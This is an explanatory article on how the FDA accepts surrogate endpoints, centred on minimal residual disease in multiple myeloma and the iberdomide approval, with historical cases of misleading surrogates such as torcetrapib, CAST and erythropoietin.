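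The company takes this evidence to the review division, the FDA staff who handle drugs for that disease. If the surrogate has never supported an approval in the proposed context of use, the company can ask for a Type C surrogate endpoint meeting, which the FDA introduced in 2018. The agency encourages companies to do this early, because if it rejects a large trial's main measure after the trial is done, the company may have to run another one. The FDA can also consult an advisory committee of outside experts, whose votes do not bind it.

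Companies complain that this process is hard to predict. *Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review*, a set of draft policy proposals from Duke University's Duke-Margolis health policy institute, reports that they struggle to tell what evidence they need and how much an earlier acceptance will help them. Regulators told the institute that different outcomes may reflect real differences in disease, mechanism or evidence rather than inconsistent reviewing. Both could be true, but outsiders can't check without seeing the FDA's reasoning, so the institute proposes that the agency publish more worked examples.

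Biomarker qualification is a separate route. A company, or more often a group of companies and academics, asks the FDA to accept a biomarker for a stated context of use in any drug programme. The applicant submits a letter of intent, then a plan, then the full evidence. Once the FDA qualifies the biomarker, other developers can rely on it within that context without arguing the case again. The FDA also qualifies biomarkers that are not surrogates, such as those used to select patients or detect side effects. Qualification is optional, and a company can instead agree a surrogate with the review division for its own drug alone.

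### The public table

Congress required the FDA to publish a list of the surrogates behind its approvals in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The agency released it in July 2018, with 101 entries for adults and 56 for children. To compile it, staff searched the minutes of 2,444 meetings that the FDA had held with companies before their large trials, as well as 219 meetings about trial protocols, according to the FDA's *Public Posting of a Comprehensive Surrogate Endpoint Table*. The list has five columns, and these four entries are typical:

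| Disease or use | Patients | Surrogate | Type of approval | Drug mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | Patients with hypertension | Blood pressure | Traditional | Any |
| Alzheimer's disease | Mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia | Reduction in amyloid beta plaques | Accelerated | Monoclonal antibody |
| Solid tumours | Breast cancer | Pathological complete response | Accelerated | Any |
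| Osteoporosis | Men | Bone mineral density | Traditional | Bisphosphonate, parathyroid hormone analog or RANK ligand inhibitor |

The table's entries give little detail. For tuberculosis, the table lists only "sputum culture conversion to negative," whereas the label of the drug bedaquiline defines the surrogate as the time until the first of two consecutive negative sputum cultures taken at least 25 days apart. The table also omits drug names, partly because some entries come from drugs still in development, and it includes surrogates that the FDA would accept but that no approved drug has yet used. Most importantly, it doesn't give the evidence for any entry. The reasons for classing a surrogate as validated or reasonably likely were also beyond the scope of the article in which FDA staff described the table, Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak's *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate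 Endpoints* (2022).

An entry therefore sets a precedent but doesn't guarantee that the FDA will accept the surrogate again. The FDA still decides case by case, considering the context of use and which treatments are already available. The breast cancer entry shows how lenient the lower standard can be. In the pooled breast cancer trials, treatment effects on pathological complete response barely predicted effects on recurrence and death, yet the FDA accepts the measure for accelerated approval of drugs with any mechanism.

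The rule on context of use is strictest for bone density. For postmenopausal women with osteoporosis, the table lists new vertebral fractures visible on an X-ray. For men, and for patients with osteoporosis caused by steroid treatment, it lists bone density, but a footnote allows this only after the company has shown that its drug prevents vertebral fractures in postmenopausal women.

The company must first run a trial that counts fractures in the group where they are common enough to count. If the drug prevents fractures there and also raises bone density, a similar rise in men is good evidence that it will protect them too. Male bone may not respond in the same way as female bone, but assuming that it does is a much smaller assumption than that every drug that makes bone denser also makes it stronger.

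The FDA is supposed to update the table every six months. The agency says it stops accepting a surrogate for a use, and leaves it out of the table, if the surrogate supported an accelerated approval and the confirmatory trials then failed. But the table still lists delivery before 37 weeks as a surrogate for a progesterone analog in women with a previous preterm birth. The FDA approved Makena, one such drug, for that use and withdrew the approval in 2023 after the confirmatory trial failed. Either the agency has not applied its rule, or it has a reason for keeping the entry that it doesn't give in the table.

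### Minimal residual disease in myeloma

Multiple myeloma is a cancer of plasma cells, which are immune cells in the bone marrow. Better drugs have raised typical survival after diagnosis from about 3.5 years in the late 1990s to more than 10 recently, so trials that wait for deaths, or even for the cancer to progress, take a very long time. Companies used to win accelerated approval by showing that the cancer shrank in enough patients. But more than 90 percent of newly diagnosed patients respond to the newest treatments, so a better drug has little room to raise that rate.

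Minimal residual disease (MRD) is the cancer that remains after treatment, in amounts too small for routine tests to detect. Laboratories look for it in bone marrow by sorting the cells according to their surface proteins or sequencing their DNA. A patient is MRD-negative if the test finds fewer than about one cancer cell in 100,000 normal cells. The proposed surrogate was the share of patients who were MRD-negative and in complete response, meaning routine tests found no cancer.

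The University of Miami and an international consortium called i2TEAMM each asked the FDA to accept MRD as a surrogate endpoint. Before analysing any outcomes, the Miami group agreed with the FDA to count MRD results from around 12 months after patients entered the trial. The consortium found 29 suitable trials but obtained patient data from only 20, with 12,926 patients. Five of the other nine trials had not finished collecting their main results.

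The FDA pooled data from both groups and ran its own analysis. For the individual-level association it used an odds ratio. Suppose that 75 percent of MRD-negative patients go four years without progression, which is odds of 3 to 1, while 33 percent of other patients do, which is odds of 0.5 to 1. The odds ratio is then 3/0.5 = 6. For the trial-level association it used R². These are its results for MRD at 12 months:

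| Patients | Number | Individual-level odds ratio | Trial-level R², progression-free survival (95% interval) | Trial-level R², overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly diagnosed, fit for a stem cell transplant | 4,993 | 3.4 | 0.35 (0 to 0.77) | 0.36 |
| Newly diagnosed, not fit for one | 3,974 | 7.3 | 0.83 (0.61 to 1) | 0.34 |
| Relapsed, or no longer responding to treatment | 1,835 | 7.7 | 0.00 (0 to 0.10) | 0.12 |

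MRD-negative patients did much better in all three groups. But the trial-level association between MRD and progression-free survival was strong in only one group, and the association with overall survival was weak in all three. In relapsed patients, a drug's effect on MRD did not predict its effect on progression at all, even though that group had the highest individual-level odds ratio.

The figures for relapsed patients come from only four comparisons, so neither the zero nor its narrow interval is very reliable. In several of these trials, fewer than 5 percent of control patients became MRD-negative, which makes the measured effect on MRD unstable. The FDA therefore also pooled all three groups and found an R² between 0.51 and 0.61. The pooled estimate is more useful only if MRD predicts progression equally well in all three groups, and the separate results give some reason to doubt that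 it does.

The two groups drew different conclusions from similar data. The Miami researchers wrote that a drug with a strong effect on MRD was highly likely to delay progression too. The consortium concluded that the evidence was good enough for accelerated approval but did not show that MRD could fully replace progression-free survival. The consortium's conclusion fits the FDA's figures much better.

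Progression-free survival is also a surrogate. The FDA's table lists it for traditional approval in myeloma, so the researchers were largely testing one surrogate against another.

### The committee's vote and the guidance

The FDA presented the evidence to its Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee on 12 April 2024, with no particular drug under review. All twelve voting members agreed that the evidence supported MRD as an endpoint for accelerated approval. According to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024), they based their votes on the patient-level data and on biological plausibility. A few called the evidence in relapsed disease weaker, though most thought it adequate and attributed the poor correlation to the small number of patients. Some worried that trials using MRD would miss part of a drug's toxicity, and others said the safeguards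 of accelerated approval would protect patients.

The argument from plausibility was that the FDA already accepted tumour shrinkage for accelerated approval in myeloma, and MRD measures the same thing more sensitively. This shows that MRD is at least as good as the measure it replaces, but not that either one predicts survival.

The FDA reminded the committee of BELLINI, a trial that added the drug venetoclax to standard treatment for relapsed myeloma. Venetoclax improved MRD, response and progression-free survival, but more patients died with it than with standard treatment alone. If the FDA had relied only on MRD, it would have approved the drug.

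The FDA followed the vote with draft guidance in January 2026, the FDA's *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma* (2026). It isn't binding, but it describes the kind of trial that the agency wants:

- The trial should preferably randomise patients, so that the company can seek accelerated approval on MRD and then follow the same patients for progression and survival.
- It should finish enrolling before anyone analyses MRD, because early results could leak and lead patients in the control arm to drop out.
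- The company should measure overall survival at least as a check on safety.
- Patients without an MRD result stay in the denominator, so the company can't improve its figure by losing samples.

The FDA considers there to be too little evidence for several uses, including maintenance treatment and smouldering myeloma, an early stage without symptoms. It also says it is unknown whether the results apply to CAR-T therapy, which uses a patient's own modified immune cells, because the pooled analyses included no CAR-T trials. Commenters on the draft wanted more examples of appropriate use and asked the agency to extend the guidance to other blood cancers (Craven, 2026, *Commenters seek clarity, expansion of multiple myeloma accelerated approval draft guidance*).

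The agency calls MRD an "intermediate clinical endpoint", but its own glossary reserves that term for real benefits to the patient. Patients cannot feel the difference between one cancer cell in 10,000 and one in 100,000. By the statutory definition, MRD is a reasonably likely surrogate, and the table lists it as a surrogate in acute lymphoblastic leukaemia. The legal effect is the same under either name. The Cancer Letter's *FDA's guidance on MRD in MM goes beyond the ODAC vote* (2026) explains that the agency did not classify MRD as a validated surrogate because the trial-level correlations were so uneven.

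### Iberdomide

On 13 August 2026 the FDA granted accelerated approval to iberdomide, a Bristol Myers Squibb pill for myeloma that has returned after at least one earlier treatment. The company's randomised trial, EXCALIBER-RRMM, compared iberdomide plus daratumumab and dexamethasone with an established combination of bortezomib, daratumumab and dexamethasone. It enrolled 939 patients, and the main analysis covered the first 420 who received either the chosen dose of iberdomide or the established combination. According to the FDA (2026), 41 percent of patients in the iberdomide arm reached an MRD-negative complete response at some point, against 21 percent in the other arm.

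A difference of 20 percentage points is large and very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001), but it may be too small to predict a delay in progression. The odds of an MRD-negative complete response were 0.41/0.59 = 0.69 with iberdomide and 0.21/0.79 = 0.27 without it, an odds ratio of 2.6. In the FDA's analysis of all three patient groups together, the surrogate threshold effect was an odds ratio between 3.25 and 3.82. With 21 percent in the control arm, iberdomide would have had to reach about 46 to 50 percent to meet that threshold. For relapsed patients alone, the correlation was too weak for the FDA to calculate any threshold.

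The comparison is rough, because the threshold is for MRD at 9 or 12 months and the iberdomide trial counted MRD at any time. The FDA had also tested the any-time measure in relapsed patients, and found a trial-level R² of 0.11 (0 to 0.62). Counting results at any time may also have favoured iberdomide. Shah, Miandad and colleagues (2026), in *Iberdomide enters multiple myeloma care*, point out that patients took it until their cancer progressed, while the other arm stopped bortezomib after eight cycles. They think the gap is too wide for longer treatment alone to explain, which seems right.

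Newer studies have not settled whether minimal residual disease (MRD) is a good surrogate in multiple myeloma. Ntanasis‐Stathopoulos, Filippatos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Minimal Residual Disease Negativity as a Surrogate Endpoint for Treatment Efficacy*, analysed trials with 15,304 patients. In newly diagnosed patients, larger treatment effects on MRD went with larger effects on progression-free survival. In relapsed patients, the slope of this relationship was about a sixth as steep and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.635). *Leveraging AI to Evaluate Minimal Residual Disease Endpoint Surrogacy in Multiple Myeloma* reports a trial-level R² of 0.71 (0.52 to 0.89) across 20 comparisons, but that figure combines all the patient groups.

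None of this makes the approval improper. The law requires only that a surrogate be reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit, a much lower standard than a confident prediction. The FDA may also have seen early data on progression and survival that its announcement omits. Shah and colleagues expect the same trial to report both outcomes. Until then, the public evidence shows that iberdomide clears more of the cancer than a standard treatment, but not that patients live longer or even go longer without progression.

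### Ivonescimab

Three months later the FDA rejected a drug that had improved a more established surrogate, the time until the cancer progresses or the patient dies. Summit Therapeutics had tested adding ivonescimab to chemotherapy in patients with a genetic form of lung cancer that had progressed after a targeted drug. *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the combination delayed progression or death by more than two months compared with chemotherapy alone, but did not initially extend survival. According to the company, the FDA decided that the delay was not enough on its own to "support a positive benefit-risk profile."

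The FDA's table lists progression-free survival for this kind of lung cancer, for both traditional and accelerated approval, so the rejection shows that a listing does not guarantee approval. According to a footnote, the type of approval depends on factors such as the size and duration of the effect, the remaining uncertainty and the other treatments available. Two months is a modest gain for a drug that patients take on top of chemotherapy.

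The other difference from iberdomide is that Summit's trial had already produced a disappointing survival result, while the iberdomide trial had not yet reported survival. It makes sense for a regulator to use a clinical outcome when it has one, since a surrogate only substitutes for missing evidence. But the same effect on a surrogate may then help a company more before the survival data arrive than after, so approval can depend on when the company applies.

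### How strong the evidence is for the listed surrogates

Joshua Wallach of Emory University and colleagues studied 37 surrogates from the FDA's table, covering 21 chronic diseases other than cancer, in a 2024 JAMA paper (reported by Craven, 2024, in Regulatory Focus). They searched for published meta-analyses that compared treatment effects on the surrogate with treatment effects on a clinical outcome, and found none for 22 of the 37 (59 percent).

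For the other 15 surrogates, the researchers found 54 meta-analyses covering 109 pairings of a surrogate with an outcome. Only 59 of these pairings had a reported R², and they rated the evidence as strong for 10 of them.

This matters most for traditional approval, which doesn't require the company to confirm the benefit afterwards. Craven writes that 17 surrogates, or 77 percent, were on the FDA's list for traditional approval. Seventeen is 77 percent of 22, so the percentage apparently refers to the 22 surrogates without a meta-analysis. If so, the FDA treats most of the surrogates with no published trial-level evidence as validated. That is hard to reconcile with Craven's report that the agency requires at least a meta-analysis for traditional approval.

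The study is limited because it could count only published meta-analyses, while the FDA holds unpublished data from companies. Some old surrogates may also need less statistical proof because the marker is so close to the disease. For example, doctors don't need a meta-analysis to know that lowering dangerously high potassium helps a patient, though they might need one to know how much.

Joseph Ross of Yale, the study's senior author, accepts that some surrogates are strong, such as a breathing test in chronic lung disease. He wants the FDA to publish a summary of the evidence for each entry and to say so when there is none. If the FDA has better evidence than the published literature, publishing these summaries would take little effort and answer much of the criticism.

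The FDA has no formula because the strength of evidence it requires depends on the setting. An R² of 0.5 might be acceptable for a fatal disease with no treatment, provided that the company must confirm the benefit, but unacceptable for a mild disease with several good drugs. A strict threshold would also cause practical problems, since even a good surrogate would seldom meet IQWiG's standard with only a handful of trials. These are good arguments against a single threshold, but they don't justify leaving the evidence out of the table. Without that evidence, nobody outside the agency can tell whether an exception was carefully reasoned or the decision was weak.

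### European health technology bodies

In Europe, the health technology bodies that advise on whether public insurance should pay for drugs are separate from the agencies that license them, and are generally more sceptical of surrogates. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework, now accepted by many of these bodies, that ranks the evidence in three levels. The lowest is biological plausibility, the next is an individual-level association, and the highest is a trial-level association from randomised trials. The MRD committee relied mainly on the lower two.

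Practice varies more than the framework suggests. In an analysis of 291 assessments by nine agencies, 61 relied on surrogates, and the agencies treated them very differently. Taylor and colleagues looked at six European countries and found that only the German and British bodies had specified what validation requires. IQWiG's correlation threshold of 0.85 (an R² of about 0.72) also appears in the guidance for the European Union's new joint assessments of drugs, but there is no internationally agreed minimum.

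Some surrogates meet the strict standard. In chronic kidney disease, researchers use the rate at which the kidneys lose filtering capacity as a surrogate for kidney failure. Data from 66 trials gave a trial-level R² of 0.97 (0.82 to 1.00). Even the lower limit corresponds to a correlation of 0.91, above IQWiG's threshold. The result somewhat overstates the surrogate's strength, because the outcome it predicts includes reaching a very low filtering rate as well as dialysis and transplants. Still, the evidence is far stronger than what the FDA had for MRD, and both the FDA and the European Medicines Agency accept the measure for ordinary approval.

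MRD would not pass IQWiG's test. IQWiG would want evidence that MRD correlates with an outcome that matters to patients, such as overall survival, and the FDA's intervals for that correlation are so wide in all three groups of myeloma patients that IQWiG would have to call it "unclear". IQWiG would then turn to the surrogate threshold effect. For MRD at 12 months and overall survival, the FDA estimates this as an odds ratio of 5.8 for newly diagnosed patients who are fit for a transplant and 12.3 for those who are not, and it has no estimate for relapsed patients. On those figures, IQWiG could not conclude anything about survival from iberdomide's odds ratio of 2.6.

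## Why some accepted surrogates misled

Some markers failed as surrogates only after doctors had relied on them to prescribe drugs to hundreds of thousands of people. In 1996 the biostatisticians Fleming and DeMets sorted such failures by cause in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, with four diagrams of how a disease, a treatment, a marker and a clinical outcome can be connected.

In one diagram, the marker is correlated with the disease but doesn't contribute to the harm. In two others, the disease harms patients by several paths and the marker lies on only one of them, so it can exaggerate a treatment's benefit or miss it. In the last, the treatment affects the patient in ways unrelated to the disease process. Fleming and DeMets thought this was usually the most plausible explanation for a misleading surrogate, because people don't look for effects they don't expect.

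Later trials suggested that a surrogate can also mislead when a treatment pushes the marker beyond the range in which better readings went with better health. The diagrams don't include this cause.

Fleming and DeMets called their classification speculative because researchers rarely fully understand a disease or a drug, even after a trial has failed. Most of the cases below fit more than one cause.

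### A marker off the causal path

People with more HDL cholesterol, the "good" kind, have fewer heart attacks. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports the trial that ended the drug's development. The trial randomised 15,067 patients to the statin atorvastatin with or without torcetrapib. After a year, HDL had risen by 72 percent in the torcetrapib group, and LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, had fallen by 25 percent.

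Both changes looked beneficial, but patients on torcetrapib had 25 percent more cardiovascular events and a 58 percent higher death rate (hazard ratio 1.58, 95 percent confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19). The investigators had planned to follow patients for an average of 4.5 years, but according to NEJM Clinician, they halted the trial in December 2006, after a median of 550 days.

Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) notes that torcetrapib had raised blood pressure in earlier, smaller trials, which was an early warning. In the large trial it raised systolic pressure by 5.4 points and also increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Blood pressure may not explain the deaths, however. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose pressure rose more had a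 lower death rate than those whose pressure rose less. Because this compares patients rather than treatments, it can't rule out blood pressure as a cause.

At the time, nobody could tell whether torcetrapib itself was harmful or whether raising HDL by blocking CETP was useless or harmful. Two later CETP blockers helped to answer this. Dalcetrapib raised HDL by about 30 percent and barely changed LDL, and in a trial of 15,871 patients, reported in 2012, it made no difference to cardiovascular events. Anacetrapib doubled HDL and also lowered LDL. In a trial of 30,449 patients, reported in 2017, it cut coronary events by 9 percent, about what its effect on LDL would predict. So blocking CETP is not dangerous in itself, and torcetrapib's harm most likely came from its other effects. Raising HDL this way seems to do nothing for the heart.

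A trial-level analysis in 2006 could hardly have predicted the deaths. Few drugs had raised HDL much, and those that did usually changed LDL too, so the estimated slope for HDL alone would have been very uncertain. That uncertainty was a good reason not to approve a drug based on HDL. Pfizer ran the outcome trial before the drug reached the market.

The count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, is a second case. Patients with higher counts stay healthier, and interleukin-2, an immune-signalling protein, raises the count. In the ESPRIT trial, 4,111 people with HIV took antiretroviral drugs with or without interleukin-2. The interleukin-2 group averaged about 160 more CD4 cells per cubic millimetre, but just as many developed serious infections or died. Fleming and Powers make the same point about pregnancy in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (2012). Women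 with higher CD4 counts are less likely to infect their babies, but only because they have less virus, so giving them interleukin-2 late in pregnancy would not protect the baby.

### Effects the marker does not register

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats from the lower chambers of the heart. These patients are almost four times as likely to die of cardiac complications. Encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats very well, and the FDA approved them for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias. Doctors reasoned that the drugs would also protect patients with milder arrhythmias. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took these drugs or a third one, moricizine, according to Fleming and DeMets. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes*, point out that the use after heart attacks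 was off-label, so doctors, more than the FDA, had accepted the surrogate for these patients.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in 1987. Each had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with few or no symptoms. Before randomisation, the researchers openly gave each patient the drugs to find one that suppressed the arrhythmia. They randomised only the 1,727 patients, three quarters of those recruited, for whom they found one, so everyone in the comparison had already responded on the surrogate.

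The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months of follow-up. Of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0 percent). That is about one extra death for every 22 people treated. The researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989 but continued with moricizine until August 1991, when they stopped it too because of excess deaths.

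The most likely explanation is that the drugs trigger dangerous arrhythmias as well as suppressing harmless ones, but this may not be the whole explanation. In the final count, 17 patients on the drugs died of cardiac causes other than arrhythmia, mostly heart attacks with shock, compared with 5 on placebo.

*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) reports that the manufacturers' databases covered more than 3,000 patients and showed no sign of the harm. But those data could not easily reveal it, because patients with heart disease often die anyway, and only a randomised control group shows how many deaths to expect without the drug.

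Small randomised trials had produced some warnings. John Hampton, a cardiologist in Nottingham, described one in the James Lind Library. In 1980 his team tested a similar drug, lorcainide, in patients who had just had a heart attack. It suppressed arrhythmias, but 9 of 48 patients on the drug died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. The team had designed the trial to measure arrhythmias, so they attributed the deaths to chance. Several journals rejected the paper, and it was not published until 1993. In another early trial, by Gottlieb and colleagues, aprindine reduced arrhythmias for a year but had no significant effect on deaths.

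In *The true lorcainide story*, Chalmers (2015) argues that many people would have lived longer if doctors had heeded the systematic reviews of the late 1980s, even without the lorcainide result. A 1988 review of 14 trials found that the odds of early death were about a third higher on antiarrhythmic drugs, though the confidence interval ran from a 2 percent reduction to a 95 percent increase. Those trials mostly tested short courses of lidocaine in hospital, not months of tablets at home.

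*Effects of prophylactic antiarrhythmic drug therapy in acute myocardial infarction* (1993) pools 138 trials, and the results allow a rough trial-level test of the surrogate:

| Drug class | Trials | Deaths on drug | Deaths in control group | Odds ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class I (includes encainide, flecainide and lidocaine) | 51 | 660 of 11,712 | 571 of 11,517 | 1.14 (1.01 to 1.28) |
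| Beta-blockers | 55 | 1,464 of 26,973 | 1,727 of 26,295 | 0.81 (0.75 to 0.87) |
| Amiodarone | 8 | 77 of 778 | 101 of 779 | 0.71 (0.51 to 0.97) |
| Calcium channel blockers | 24 | 982 of 10,154 | 949 of 10,188 | 1.04 (0.95 to 1.14) |

Class I drugs suppressed extra beats but raised the death rate. Beta-blockers reduced deaths, although Hampton's team had found that they had little or no effect on arrhythmias after a heart attack. Relying on this surrogate, the team lost interest in beta-blockers and turned to lorcainide.

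The pooled figures presumably include CAST. Without its final 63 deaths on the drugs and 26 on placebo, the odds ratio for class I drugs would be about 1.08, which could easily be chance. A trial-level analysis before CAST would therefore have shown that dozens of trials had found no reduction in deaths. That should have been enough to reject the surrogate, even though it would not have proved that the drugs killed people.

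Sodium fluoride, a simpler example, increases bone density, and doctors prescribed it widely for osteoporosis without FDA approval. In a four-year trial of 202 women, it raised the density of the lower spine by 35 percent. But women on fluoride had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 on placebo, and they also had slightly more spinal fractures. The researchers concluded that fluoride made bones denser but more brittle. A density scan measures how much mineral a bone contains, not how well it is built, which is a good reason for the FDA to require companies to show fewer fractures before they can rely on density.

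### A disease with several paths

A Swedish trial compared two whooping cough vaccines with a control. One reduced cases by 85 percent and the other by 58 percent, but the less effective vaccine produced better antibody responses to two of the main bacterial proteins. Fleming and Powers think the most likely reason is that the more effective vaccine also contained two other components, which produced immunity that those antibody tests did not measure.

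A marker can also hide a benefit if the treatment doesn't work through it. Children with chronic granulomatous disease have immune cells that swallow bacteria but can't kill them. Researchers planned a trial of interferon gamma that was too short to measure more than whether the cells killed more bacteria. Before it began, they redesigned it to measure serious infections. Interferon cut these by 70 percent but had no detectable effect on bacterial killing, so the original trial would have led them to discard an effective drug.

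In sickle cell disease, abnormal haemoglobin clumps together when it gives up oxygen, which stiffens the red blood cells. The stiff cells harm patients in at least two ways. They break down early, which causes anaemia, and they block small blood vessels, which causes pain, strokes and organ damage. Voxelotor makes haemoglobin hold on to its oxygen so that it clumps less.

In the HOPE trial of 274 patients, 51 percent of those on the higher dose gained more than 1 gram of haemoglobin per decilitre of blood in 24 weeks, compared with 7 percent on placebo. The FDA granted accelerated approval in November 2019 on that result. The trial found no significant difference in pain crises.

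Pfizer withdrew voxelotor worldwide in September 2024, saying that its benefits no longer outweighed its risks. Later studies had shown more pain crises and more deaths among patients who took it. In a trial of 236 children at high risk of stroke, 8 died on voxelotor and 2 on placebo, though that difference alone could be due to chance. The trial's main measure was the speed of blood flow in the brain, another surrogate.

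There was reason to doubt the surrogate in 2019. Haemoglobin that holds oxygen more tightly also releases less of it to the tissues, and some haematologists had warned that a higher reading might not mean better oxygen supply. An earlier drug, senicapoc, had raised haemoglobin and slowed the breakdown of red cells, but its large trial, published in 2011, found no reduction in pain crises. Hydroxyurea, the standard treatment, raises haemoglobin and does reduce crises, though it works mainly by increasing a different form of haemoglobin. A trial-level analysis would have included very few drugs, and their results conflicted. Support for the surrogate came mostly from the finding that patients with higher haemoglobin had fewer complications.

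### Pushing a marker too far

Patients with failing kidneys become anaemic because they lack erythropoietin, the hormone that prompts the bone marrow to make red cells. Synthetic versions such as epoetin spare them many blood transfusions. Patients with higher haemoglobin also lived longer, so raising every patient's haemoglobin to a normal level seemed sensible.

The Normal Hematocrit trial tested this in 1,233 patients with kidney failure. Haematocrit is the share of the blood made up of red cells. The researchers aimed for 42 percent, a normal level, in one group and 30 percent in the other. In the group with the 42 percent target, 38 more patients died or had a heart attack, a 30 percent higher rate. But across both groups combined, the risk of death was about 30 percent lower for every 10-point rise in haematocrit.

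Both results can be true because sicker patients respond less to the drug. A low haematocrit identifies patients who were already likely to die, while a higher dose adds risks such as blood clots. This single trial shows the difference between an individual-level and a trial-level association.

The trial, published in 1998, had enrolled people who already had heart disease, and doctors kept aiming for high haemoglobin in other patients. In the CHOIR trial (2006), researchers assigned 1,432 people with chronic kidney disease to a haemoglobin target of 13.5 or 11.3 grams per decilitre. Deaths, heart attacks, strokes and hospital stays for heart failure, taken together, were 34 percent more frequent with the higher target. In TREAT (2009), 4,038 patients with diabetes and kidney disease took darbepoetin or a placebo, and 101 had strokes on the drug compared with 53 on placebo. Trials in cancer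 patients also found more deaths. The FDA added its strongest warning to the drugs in 2007, and in 2011 it told doctors to use no more of them than patients need to avoid transfusions.

Trial-level evidence would have helped here, because the first large outcome trial pointed towards harm eight years before CHOIR. However, that trial was not conclusive by itself.

Raising haemoglobin from a very low level helps patients by sparing them transfusions. The mistake was assuming that the benefit continued up to the normal level. Fleming and Powers blame the harm on the drugs' side effects rather than on the higher haemoglobin itself, but these trials can't separate the two because patients reached the higher levels by taking more of the drug.

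ACCORD tested the same kind of assumption in type 2 diabetes. Doctors monitor the disease with HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with glucose attached, which reflects average blood sugar over about three months. Studies that followed patients had found that those with lower HbA1c had fewer heart attacks and deaths, with no obvious level below which the advantage stopped. In 1998, a British trial showed that lowering HbA1c in newly diagnosed patients reduced damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes and kidneys. The effect on heart attacks just missed statistical significance.

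The ACCORD researchers randomised 10,251 patients who had heart disease or a high risk of it. The intensive group aimed for an HbA1c below 6 percent, a normal level, and the standard group for 7 to 7.9 percent. After a year the median was 6.4 percent in the intensive group and 7.5 percent in the standard group. The researchers ended the intensive treatment in February 2008, after an average of 3.5 years, because 257 patients in that group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group (hazard ratio 1.22, 1.01 to 1.46).

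A later analysis of ACCORD found that the extra deaths in the intensive group were mostly among patients whose HbA1c had stayed above 7 percent despite treatment. This fits poorly with low blood sugar as the cause, even though severe episodes were about three times as common in the intensive group. The cause may instead have been the drugs, or the effort to force down HbA1c in patients whose levels stayed high. ACCORD is therefore clearer evidence that the treatment strategy was harmful than that a low HbA1c is.

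A trial-level analysis would probably not have predicted ACCORD's result. When researchers later pooled ACCORD with three other large trials, covering about 27,000 patients, intensive treatment slightly reduced cardiovascular events and had no clear effect on deaths. HbA1c is a poor surrogate for survival but remains a good one for small-vessel damage, and Fleming and Powers class it as validated for that purpose.

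A surrogate can also hide harm or understate benefit. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* describes rosiglitazone, which regulators approved in 1999 and 2000 because it lowered HbA1c. Later trials linked it to more heart failure and possibly more heart attacks. European regulators took it off the market in 2010, and the FDA restricted it until 2013. After these safety concerns emerged, the FDA began requiring companies to rule out cardiovascular harm from new diabetes drugs. In one of the resulting trials, which had 7,020 patients, empagliflozin lowered HbA1c by only about half a percentage point or less but reduced deaths by 32 percent. Its benefit does not seem to depend much on lowering glucose.

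### Surrogates that held up

Blood pressure has the strongest record as a surrogate, but in 1996 Fleming and DeMets were still worried about newer drugs that lower it. No completed trial had tested whether calcium channel blockers prevented heart attacks or deaths in people whose only problem was high blood pressure, and some studies suggested harm.

Later trials mostly relieved that worry. In June 2005, an FDA advisory committee reviewed evidence from trials that had enrolled about 500,000 patients in total, including data on calcium channel blockers and four other classes of drug. A drug's effect on systolic pressure predicted its effect on cardiovascular events well.

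Fleming and Powers report that a drug's effect on blood pressure predicted its effect on stroke very well, on heart attacks and deaths less well, and on heart failure poorly. In the ALLHAT trial, patients on the calcium channel blocker amlodipine had about as many heart attacks as patients on a diuretic, but 38 percent more heart failure. Blood pressure can also mislead about individual drugs. *The Use of Surrogate Endpoints in Regulating Medicines for Cardio-Renal Disease* (Schievink, Lambers Heerspink and colleagues, 2014) cites aliskiren, which lowered blood pressure but was linked to more strokes in a trial of patients with diabetes.

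LDL cholesterol would have failed a trial-level test in 1990. Fleming and DeMets describe an overview of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, including diets, hormones and fibrates. On average, the treatments lowered cholesterol by 10 percent and deaths from coronary disease by 9 percent, but increased deaths from other causes by 24 percent, so total deaths rose by 1 percent. A Scandinavian trial of simvastatin, a statin, later found that the drug lowered cholesterol by 25 percent and total deaths by 30 percent.

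By 2010, researchers had pooled 26 statin trials, with about 170,000 patients, and found that each reduction of 1 millimole per litre in LDL cut major vascular events by about a fifth. Ezetimibe and the PCSK9 inhibitors, which lower LDL by different mechanisms, have since also reduced events.

Even this relationship would not have predicted the harm from torcetrapib. The drug lowered LDL by about half a millimole per litre, which on the statin evidence should have prevented roughly 12 percent of major vascular events, but patients who took it had 25 percent more. Fleming and Powers use the term "bridging" for applying a surrogate that works for one class of drug to another class, and they consider torcetrapib a clear example of the danger.

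In the Concorde trial of 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms, immediate treatment with zidovudine kept CD4 counts 30 to 35 cells higher than deferred treatment. But 175 people in the immediate group progressed or died, compared with 171 in the deferred group, and 95 in the immediate group died, compared with 76. Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, became a surrogate after CD4 counts had proved a poor one. In 1996 Fleming and DeMets suspected that viral load might mislead too, because the new protease inhibitors reduced it greatly but only briefly.

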